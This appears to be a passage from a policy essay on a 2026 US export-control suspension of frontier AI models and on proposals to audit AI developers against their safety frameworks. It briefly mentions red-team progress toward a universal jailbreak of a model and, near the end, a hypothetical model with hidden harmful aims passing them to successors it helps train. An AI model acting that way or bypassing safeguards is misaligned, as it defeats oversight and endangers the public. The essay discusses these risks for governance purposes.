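Because the Commerce Department published no reasons for the June action, people still disagree about what prompted it. Most accounts trace it to Amazon, whose researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about software vulnerabilities. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought such information far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. But News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that points to Britain's AI Security Institute. Four days before the order, the head of the institute's attack-testing team had said that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable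 5. That would be a much better reason to act than a few minor flaws. It would also be consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, since the team had reported only progress toward one. The department could have made clear which concern it acted on with a one-page public explanation.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the best defence of acting first. If officials believed that a jailbreak could put cyber capabilities in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. This justifies a short order without a hearing, but it does not explain why no public debate about those merits followed once the emergency was over.

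The table below shows which of seven features of an orderly licence are present in drug approval, the June order and the August framework. The drug column describes the formal rules. Cato prefers those rules to the current practice but dislikes both, and it warns that the FDA, too, could demand extra reviews for political reasons.

| Feature | Drug approval | June export-control order | August framework |
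|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes: safety and effectiveness, shown in trials | No | No: the White House withholds the text |
| Deadline | Yes, as target dates for reviews | None publicly known for lifting the order | Up to 30 days for government access, under the executive order; later stages not publicly known |
| Written reasons | Yes | A letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the concern | Not publicly known |
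| Appeal | Yes | Not publicly known; Anthropic negotiated and a customer sued | Not publicly known |
| Equal treatment | Same legal test for every applicant | No: it covered two models from one company | Not publicly known |
| Statutory basis | Yes | Claimed, but disputed | None cited in the executive order |
| Public record | Yes, for approved drugs | Partial: lawyers and reporters have quoted the letters, but the evidence is secret | No |

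The June order does better than the framework on statutory basis because Commerce had to name a law to bind Anthropic, whereas a voluntary framework needs none. Several of the unknown entries might turn out to be favorable. For example, if the framework has an appeals procedure, the White House could answer that objection by publishing the procedure.

### Whether the law allows it

Any real control over releases has to rest on a statute, since the executive order created no new powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's AI order was still in force, concluded that existing powers could not support a comprehensive licensing regime, but that several could support parts of one. It listed export controls and the Defense Production Act among the most promising.

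The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main export-control rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

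The June letter to Anthropic was of this type. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce claimed two legal grounds, including section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, in the part on emerging and foundational technologies. Lawfare called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" but considered the Pentagon's attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk legally dubious.

The weak point of the licence requirement is the word "export". When a customer abroad types a question and receives an answer, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on Anthropic's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines whether this amounts to a "release" of technology to a foreigner. Each answer clearly reaches the user, so Commerce might have restricted particular kinds of answers. Instead it required a licence for the two models as a whole, without specifying which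 controlled items they could produce. Answers that a model has not yet written are at most potentially accessible, and the bureau itself has said that potential access is not release. The essay also considers another route, in which Commerce would have classified the models under an entry on its list of controlled items.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model. If courts accepted the extension, the government could apply export law to almost any commercial AI service with foreign customers. It would have much less power over open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made available to everyone without restrictions.

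On 23 June, a customer named Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime. Legion, a small San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, employs Canadians who work from Canada, and the order cut them off from Fable 5. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) also reported the suit. Three days after Legion sued, Commerce began to ease the restrictions, which may leave the court with little to decide.

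When the Commerce Department eased its block on Mythos 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "a license will no longer be required" to give the model to a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Reddie (2026) quotes the letter in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* and notes that it did little to settle what counts as an export. The letter also shows that for two weeks Anthropic had literally needed a licence, at least for foreign users.

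Agencies normally have to announce a new rule and invite comments, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute that contains these requirements, which makes those decisions harder to challenge. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution, so its case would depend heavily on what "export" means.

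The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president steer industry for national defence. The Biden administration used section 705, which covers information gathering, to make developers report safety test results. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that such agreements could support "an effective voluntary pseudo-licensing regime", which is close to what the administration now says it has. The most forceful option is the power to allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could use it to direct scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the institute thought it unlikely to be used for chips in this way. The act's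 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any use in 2026 would depend on a later extension.

Critics who see a model as closer to a book than to a drug object to licensing on First Amendment grounds. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, argues that American law punishes harmful speech afterwards and does not make speakers ask permission first. He adds that even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. If judges accepted the comparison, they would probably look at the procedure first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and had to go to court to impose a ban. The current process,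 as far as is publicly known, has none of these safeguards. But it is far from settled that a model, as opposed to the text it produces, is speech at all, and a restriction aimed at a model's hacking ability would be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

### Who does the testing

Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. The three bodies Trump put in charge of the tests also have weaknesses. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and its latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency. The NSA escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. The Treasury understands the threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thinks it lacks the expertise to lead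 the whole government's response to AI.

CAISI, which had done the known testing before the order, has had three leaders since April. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director that month and was gone within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

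In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the White House also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies, but the Journal's sources said the centre was still testing models and coordinating with agencies. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. They could both be true if the restrictions changed over the spring, but only the halt in publication is well established.

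By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still published nothing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politicians could now alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being close to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

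A small budget does not prove that the tests are poor, and the NSA may have expertise it does not make public. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, praised CAISI's work and wanted to see it strengthened. Since June, however, outsiders have had no new CAISI assessments to judge it by. If officials delay a model because of CAISI's tests, neither the developer's competitors nor independent researchers can tell whether the tests were any good.

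### Favours and punishments

The Center for American Progress warns of favouritism and gives two hypothetical examples. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or the president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank also says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model may say in return for its release, but it cites no case of this.

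Retaliation is better documented, mostly outside the release process. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge concluded this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Burns's removal suggests that the quarrel also affected who could run the testing centre. Emil Michael, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has since made explicit a threat that developers previously had to infer from what happened in June. According to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he has said that the government will probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

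It is much less certain whether the June order itself was retaliation. Allies of the administration deny it. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks, although it had no comparable feud with that company, which suggests that security concerns mattered. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that this administration has given people little reason to trust it when it acts in secret.

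Companies on good terms with the White House may not mind officials having this discretion. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" argued that large developers could gain more from influencing it than from a comprehensive law, because being a "trusted partner" would strengthen their market position. It noted that within a day of the executive order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for that status, although the order contains no criteria for it. The advice shows what the firm's lawyers think a sensible client should do under such rules, but not that anyone has obtained favours.

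### Lost weeks and narrow access

Ball objects to release delays on economic grounds. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and the developer earns back a significant part of that in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

He gives no figures, but if a model earns its best margins for six months, a twelve-day delay takes away roughly 7% of that time. The loss is smaller if the government delays every competitor equally, because each model then stays at the frontier for longer. It is larger if only one company has to wait, or if foreign rivals sell freely in the meantime, as Castro expects they would.

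Ball also feared for the data centres now under construction, whose builders assume they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies. He thought lasting restrictions could plausibly set off a market panic and hurt the energy and manufacturing projects that depend on demand from AI. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ended too soon to test this.

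Some customers were harmed when they lost access without warning. Legion told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion was a party to the case, however, and no published figures support its description of the harm.

Ball argued that delay could also make models less safe in the long run. He agreed that it was prudent to err on the side of caution when releasing Fable, but thought some of its guardrails were too strict. In his view, Anthropic could have improved them quickly by watching how large numbers of people used the model, which would have taught it things that internal tests cannot. This argument works well for a guardrail that wrongly refuses harmless requests, but much less well if the first serious failure causes irreparable damage.

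His larger fear is that if only a small group can use the most capable systems, its members will probably be institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government, and the public will not be able to see how they use them. He considers this incompatible with a democratic republic. The known restrictions were much milder than what he fears, since GPT-5.6 became generally available within two weeks.

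### What they want instead

The critics agree that the present arrangement is bad, but they propose very different replacements. Castro opposes any form of government approval before release. He would give CAISI more money, let it test models in partnership with the companies, and concentrate on fixing the insecure software that attackers exploit. Cato also calls pre-approval undesirable for a technology that moves this fast, but it wants Congress to pass a law, mainly to define what action the government may take against AI companies and to limit that action to significant risks.

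The Center for American Progress wants a law that would also give the government power, perhaps by letting the president temporarily restrict a model if he disclosed the decision and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to override him. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Either proposal could leave the government able to stop a release, which is what Castro most wants to avoid.

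More procedure could also make the delays worse. Castro warns that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, whereas the improvised process cleared GPT-5.6 in twelve days. Officials who had to publish criteria, write reasons and answer appeals would probably take longer, at least at first. A firm deadline would do little for the developer unless the law let the model go on sale when officials missed it, and the testers would then need enough staff to finish in time.

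Ball accepts that the dangers are serious and that the government was right to think action was needed. He objects to making individual models the main focus of regulation, and would have independent experts audit the companies that build them.

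## The proposal to audit the company instead of the model

Ball set out his alternative on 26 June 2026, in the Hyperdimensional post where he also complained about the missing standard. Developers would publish safety frameworks, and the government would approve private organisations as verifiers to check whether each developer follows its framework. A developer that passed would receive a certificate, and the government or the market would penalise it for losing the certificate.

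Ball had ties to two organisations with a stake in the plan: OpenAI, his future employer, which the verifiers would audit, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, with which he was affiliated. He disclosed both ties and asked readers to treat the proposal as his own. Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs.

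Much of the first step is already law in California and New York, which passed laws in 2025, and in Illinois, which passed one in 2026. These laws make frontier developers publish their frameworks. Ball would turn them into a federal law, but he sees two gaps in them. A published framework does not show whether the company follows it. It also gives outsiders little idea of what happens inside a lab that uses its best models for research into building better ones, as all the leading labs plan to do. The verifiers would therefore check whether a company follows its framework and examine how it governs that research. Ball concedes that they would at first check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves, but he thinks nobody else can yet write better ones.

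A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would license the verifiers. It could license several, with one specialising in cyber risks, another in biological risks and another in the use of AI to improve AI. National security agencies could keep testing models, particularly for threats only they know about, but would not be the regulator.

Ball prefers private verifiers because they could pay much higher salaries than the government and buy computing power quickly. He also expects auditing to need new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI, and doubts that agencies would invent them. Britain's AISI shows that a government body can develop new tests, but the tests it has published mostly examine models, which is a narrower job than following a company's internal work for months. Ball also hopes the European Union and others would trust a private body more than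 an arm of the US government, which would spare American companies some duplicate regulation, though no foreign regulator has promised this.

Ball had made a shorter case for audits in a New York Times op-ed on 4 May, written with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's White House adviser on AI. They asked Congress to mandate "audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes" by independent expert bodies under government oversight, as quoted in The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*. AI Law Wiki (2026) summarises this as audits of frontier models, which misses the distinction Ball would later draw between auditing developers and auditing models. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* noted that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic. By late June, both men had links to companies that the audits would cover.

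### Why the company is the easier target

Ball had worked out most of his reasons a year earlier with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a developer because of a feature of the company, such as its research spending. The law would then cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it trains, protects and uses its models.

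Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. American law regulates medicines product by product, which suits an industry where development takes years and a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial companies as whole institutions, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. An AI developer's service can also become dangerous when attackers find a new jailbreak, even if the model has not changed.

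A law that targets models also has to define which ones it covers, and the usual measure, the amount of computing used in training, has become less useful. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question. The threshold would not have counted this computing, because it happens after training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

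The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are far from the frontier will exceed it. SB 1047's sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million to reduce this problem, but the law would still miss small, capable models.

More careful definitions would require legislators to decide whether to count the computing spent on a failed training run, or on generating artificial data for a later one. If a covered model designed a more efficient successor, they would also have to decide whether to cover the successor. A law could name dangerous abilities directly instead, but a developer that looked for those abilities and found them would bring regulation on itself. Executive Order 14409 has a similar problem, because a developer that never asks whether its model is covered may avoid a review.

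In his 2026 post, Ball added that developers may soon update models daily or continuously, and that each user might have a different version. A version that officials approved in March could be out of use by April. An entity-based law could instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and its precautions, and to report major decisions in between. The law would not have to define when an update becomes a new model.

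Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign intelligence service might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system because the company had not vetted its staff. Managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to stop them. Testing each model separately could also miss the danger of combining two of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable AI agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has some.

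Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argued for assessing organisations instead of individual models. He had complained to *Fortune* (2026) that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Brundage, Ball and others, defines an audit to include a developer's systems as well as its practices. Auditors of a company would therefore still test models, but they would also see how the company makes and uses them.

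### The proposed $1 billion threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would consider counting only spending on computing power. The threshold would exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the American firms producing frontier systems, which Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 to number five to ten.

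A company might try to avoid the threshold by spreading its research across several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that so few firms can claim to be at the frontier that an evasion would be easy to spot.

A spending threshold is simpler to administer than one based on computing power, but someone still has to decide which research is general-purpose, and a regulator would need access to the accounts of companies that do not publish them. Congress would also have to raise the threshold if AI spending kept growing, though probably less often than it would have to revise a technical definition.

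The threshold determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies must do, describing a range from simple disclosure to rules like those for nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and undergo continuous inspection. Regulating the company could therefore include licensing it. Ball's 2026 proposal adds the private verifiers, an idea with a longer history.

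### Regulatory markets and Fathom's verifiers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments create a market of private regulators. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and is now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield studies law and AI governance. Their fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), starts from two problems: governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that write their own rules make choices about public values for which voters cannot hold them accountable.

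In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator whose clients miss the target should lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. The system works only if the government checks the results and is willing to revoke licences.

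Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would first set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then judge companies applying for a testing license by a general principle, for example that their tests justify high confidence that skilled attackers cannot get the model to help them make such a weapon. The experts would re-examine the licensed companies often and make the principle more specific as they learned. The testing companies would have a commercial reason to invent better tests.

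These private regulators would have more power than Ball's auditors, because the government could authorise them to impose requirements on their clients and collect fines. But Hadfield and Clark warn that an industry with only two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. Frontier AI has a few more companies than that, but it may still be too small.

Fathom adapted the idea into what it calls the independent verification organization, or IVO. The government sets the safety outcomes, and licensed expert bodies compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Companies choose whether to take part. The outcomes can also cover more than catastrophic risks. A Fathom speaker mentioned child safety and data privacy, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*.

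Ball uses "independent verification organization" as another name for the bodies he has in mind, but Hadfield means something different by it. A week before Ball's post, she wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that independent verification "is not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word". She compared it to a crash test of the product, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable. She would keep participation voluntary for everyday risks but require it for catastrophic ones.

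A company with a weak framework could pass Ball's first audits but fail Hadfield's crash test. Her test comes closer to measuring what the public wants to know. But she admits that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. Ball's verifiers could start sooner, because they can use records and interviews to check whether a company kept many of its promises, even when nobody can measure the remaining danger.

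### What would make a developer accept an audit

Ball leaves open how to make companies take part. The most dependable way is a legal requirement, and he suggests that the largest labs might need certificates in order to operate at all. The certificate would then be a licence for the whole company. Losing it could shut the company down, whereas a refusal over one model stops one launch, so verifiers and officials might hesitate to withdraw a certificate for a moderate failing. Congress could instead require the audit without making the certificate a condition of doing business. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains.

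A safe harbour would reward certified companies with protection against lawsuits. The version of California's SB 813 that AI Frontiers describes would have shielded developers who met an accredited body's standards from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm. Fathom's speaker described a weaker form, a rebuttable presumption, in which a court would assume that a certified company had taken a high degree of care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either form would appeal to developers only to the extent that they fear lawsuits.

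The government could also refuse to buy models from uncertified companies, which could still sell to everyone else. But officials would find the rule hard to keep when an uncertified company had the best model. In April, for example, federal agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

Ball expects insurers and corporate customers to press labs to get certified even if no law requires it. He thinks an uncertified lab would struggle to find insurance, and that banks and other regulated businesses would avoid its models. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot cover frontier AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment of those risks, which independent verification would provide.

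The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will not develop verification themselves. That market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether customers had the protections they claimed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI, because their insurers cannot see which models the businesses run or how they control them. Insurers of the labs would also have to price a catastrophe that has never happened. AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers would have to risk their own money on their assessments.

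Every incentive except a legal requirement depends on the developer wanting customers or fearing lawsuits. These incentives would work well on a company that depends on selling its models to large businesses, but they would have much less effect on a well-funded lab that sold little and used its best model mainly for its own research, which is one of the cases that worry Ball most.

### An unreleased model and its smaller successor

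Suppose a developer finishes a large model in January and does not release it. For five months its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data. In June the developer releases a smaller, cheaper model that it trained partly on the large one's output. The table shows what officials or verifiers would examine under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | January to May: large model in internal use | June: smaller model released |
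|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers the model | Government access for up to 30 days, if the model is covered and the developer takes part |
| Licensing law like Smith's | Training licence beforehand; tests and protection against theft as conditions | Application for a release licence |
| Ball's audits | Whether the developer keeps its promises; how it governs the use of AI to build AI | Whether it ran the tests it promised; no permission needed |
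| Compulsory regulatory market | Risks from internal use, if the government's required outcomes include them | Tests by a licensed private regulator against those outcomes |
| Fathom's voluntary IVOs | Nothing, unless the developer opts in and the standard covers internal use | Verification against a government standard, if the developer opts in |

If thieves stole the large model in March, a review in June would come too late. Ball's verifiers might have noticed weak security in January and reported it. They would also know how the developer had made the smaller model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model with hidden harmful aims could pass problems on to the models it helps to build. An auditor who knew about the large model's role would know better what to look for. But a verifier that visited only once a year, in December, would learn all this after the release. Continuous audits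 would avoid that delay but cost both sides more.

A review before release might catch a weakness that an audit of the developer would miss. Suppose the smaller model's safeguards are easy to bypass, and the developer's framework promises only a routine test that fails to reveal this. The developer could run the test, pass Ball's audit and release the model. Skilled government testers might have found the weakness in June. Ball would let national security agencies keep looking for such problems but would not let them block the release.

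### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

A spending threshold would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends less. Ball's own argument makes this likely. He points out that the computing needed for a given capability falls sharply within 6 to 18 months, and says this applies to Mythos too. This makes a fixed computing threshold ineffective, but it also means that a company spending far less than $1 billion may eventually match Mythos's capabilities. A test of capability, like the one in the executive order, could in principle cover that company's model if officials knew about it.

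Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. They still favor watching the largest developers, which are likely to encounter new dangers first, and spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Audits of those developers could give the rest of society some warning, though only months ahead if Haigh's estimate of how closely open models follow the frontier is right.

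Foreign developers are a problem for both licensing and audits. The U.S. government can restrict what a Chinese company sells in the United States, but it cannot easily send an auditor to the company's offices in Hangzhou. Hadfield and Clark suggest that several countries could license the same private regulators, with each country setting the outcomes it requires, so the United States and China would not have to agree on a common standard. Each government would still have to want its companies regulated and trust the regulators it licensed. A Chinese company that sold nothing in America would have little reason to accept an American verifier.

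Open weights weaken the case for relying on periodic audits. An auditor can examine how a developer decided to publish a model, including whether it tested what the model could do once users removed its safeguards. But a critical report issued a month after publication has no effect on copies already downloaded. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report major decisions between regular disclosures, which could help if the law required the report before publication and gave the auditor time to respond.

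Critics also expect audits to favour large companies. The Dossier called the op-ed's demand regulatory capture. A high spending threshold partly addresses this objection, because small developers would have no legal duty to pay for an audit. But if banks and insurers began to require certificates, as Ball predicts, a small developer might need one anyway to win their business.

### When a certified company causes harm

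A safe harbour could protect the conduct that the audits are meant to prevent. Suppose a developer promises little in its framework, keeps those promises and receives a certificate. If someone then uses its model to attack a hospital, a full liability shield could leave the hospital unable to recover damages, even if the developer knew that its safeguards were poor. The developer would also have less reason to do more than it promised. The risk grows if developers choose and pay their verifiers, as AI Frontiers expects them to under most current proposals.

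A rebuttable presumption reduces this danger because the hospital could still present evidence of carelessness. The law could also limit the protection to the risks that the verifier examined, and withdraw it from a company that hid information. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. Each limit makes the certificate less valuable to developers, so a legislature that uses a safe harbour to attract them has to weigh their participation against the rights of people who are harmed. The legislature would have more reason to offer strong protection if the certificate showed that a developer had met a demanding standard written by someone else.

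## What the auditors would measure against

An auditor has to compare a company's conduct with a written text. For a frontier developer, that text could be its own safety framework, a general standard for managing AI, or an outside rule that sets how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards the developer must have. Suppose criminals could use a model to hack into hospital computer systems. Using the developer's framework, an auditor can determine whether the developer ran the tests and installed the filters it promised. Using a management standard, the auditor can determine whether the developer has people and procedures to find and handle such dangers. Only an outside rule that sets the acceptable level of risk would let the auditor determine whether the filters are good enough.

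### Procedures and results

The best-known management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it, from a hospital to a frontier developer. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose controls from the standard's annex, explaining any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. Certification companies check this work and return every year.

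Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one would refuse to release a model that the other would sell. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the standard among the guidance the company would follow "where appropriate" to protect its models from theft. Thirteen months after announcing the certificate, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. The standard did not prevent this, because the certifier checks that a company has a process for making such decisions but leaves the decisions to the company.

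Aircraft regulators, by contrast, specify the result required. An airliner's manufacturer must show that a failure that would bring it down is extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure because they know how often parts fail.

The three leading developers give no comparable number for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but gives no probability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is circular, because the company will consider its safeguards adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level".

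An outside rule could specify a safeguard instead of a probability. RAND has described five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer could keep away from its model's weights, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to these levels, so they are the nearest thing to a shared scale. But Google DeepMind adopts only the levels' goals, not the concrete measures RAND listed, and it quotes RAND's warning that those measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

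### Cyber attacks in three frameworks

The government's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned hacking, so cyber capability is a fair test of what an audit against the developers' frameworks would cover. The table compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's texts with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's threshold refers to zero-days, which are software flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

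| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None for cyber | "High": removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": for example, finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
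| Test | None tied to a cyber threshold | Automated tests with warning scores set in advance; deeper expert study if an internal advisory group asks for it | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold |
| Required safeguard | None specific to cyber | High: protection against theft, and against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security somewhat above RAND's level 2; for release, safeguards supported by a written safety case |
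| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation, with oversight by a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Exception because of rivals | No cyber safeguard to relax | May lower safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, under three conditions | May count the weaker protection of similar public models in favour of a release |

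An auditor who checked Anthropic against this policy would have almost nothing to report on cyber attacks. The 2025 version listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment", but Anthropic removed that entry in February 2026 without explanation. Six weeks later it announced Mythos Preview and withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. The company was more careful than its policy required, since putting the model on general sale would not have broken any promise in the policy about cyber attacks.

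Anthropic addresses cyber attacks in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. So an auditor would first have to decide which of a company's documents counts as its framework.

OpenAI has the most specific thresholds of the three, and it has already had to apply them to GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in the model, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It later placed the model at that level. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. The company did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement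 learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards.

An auditor would have to decide whether that pause covered enough of the work and whether the new safeguards amounted to the missing standard. The 2025 text is no help on the second question because OpenAI left the standard to be written later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, had already called the "High" threshold vague and said it was very unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough.

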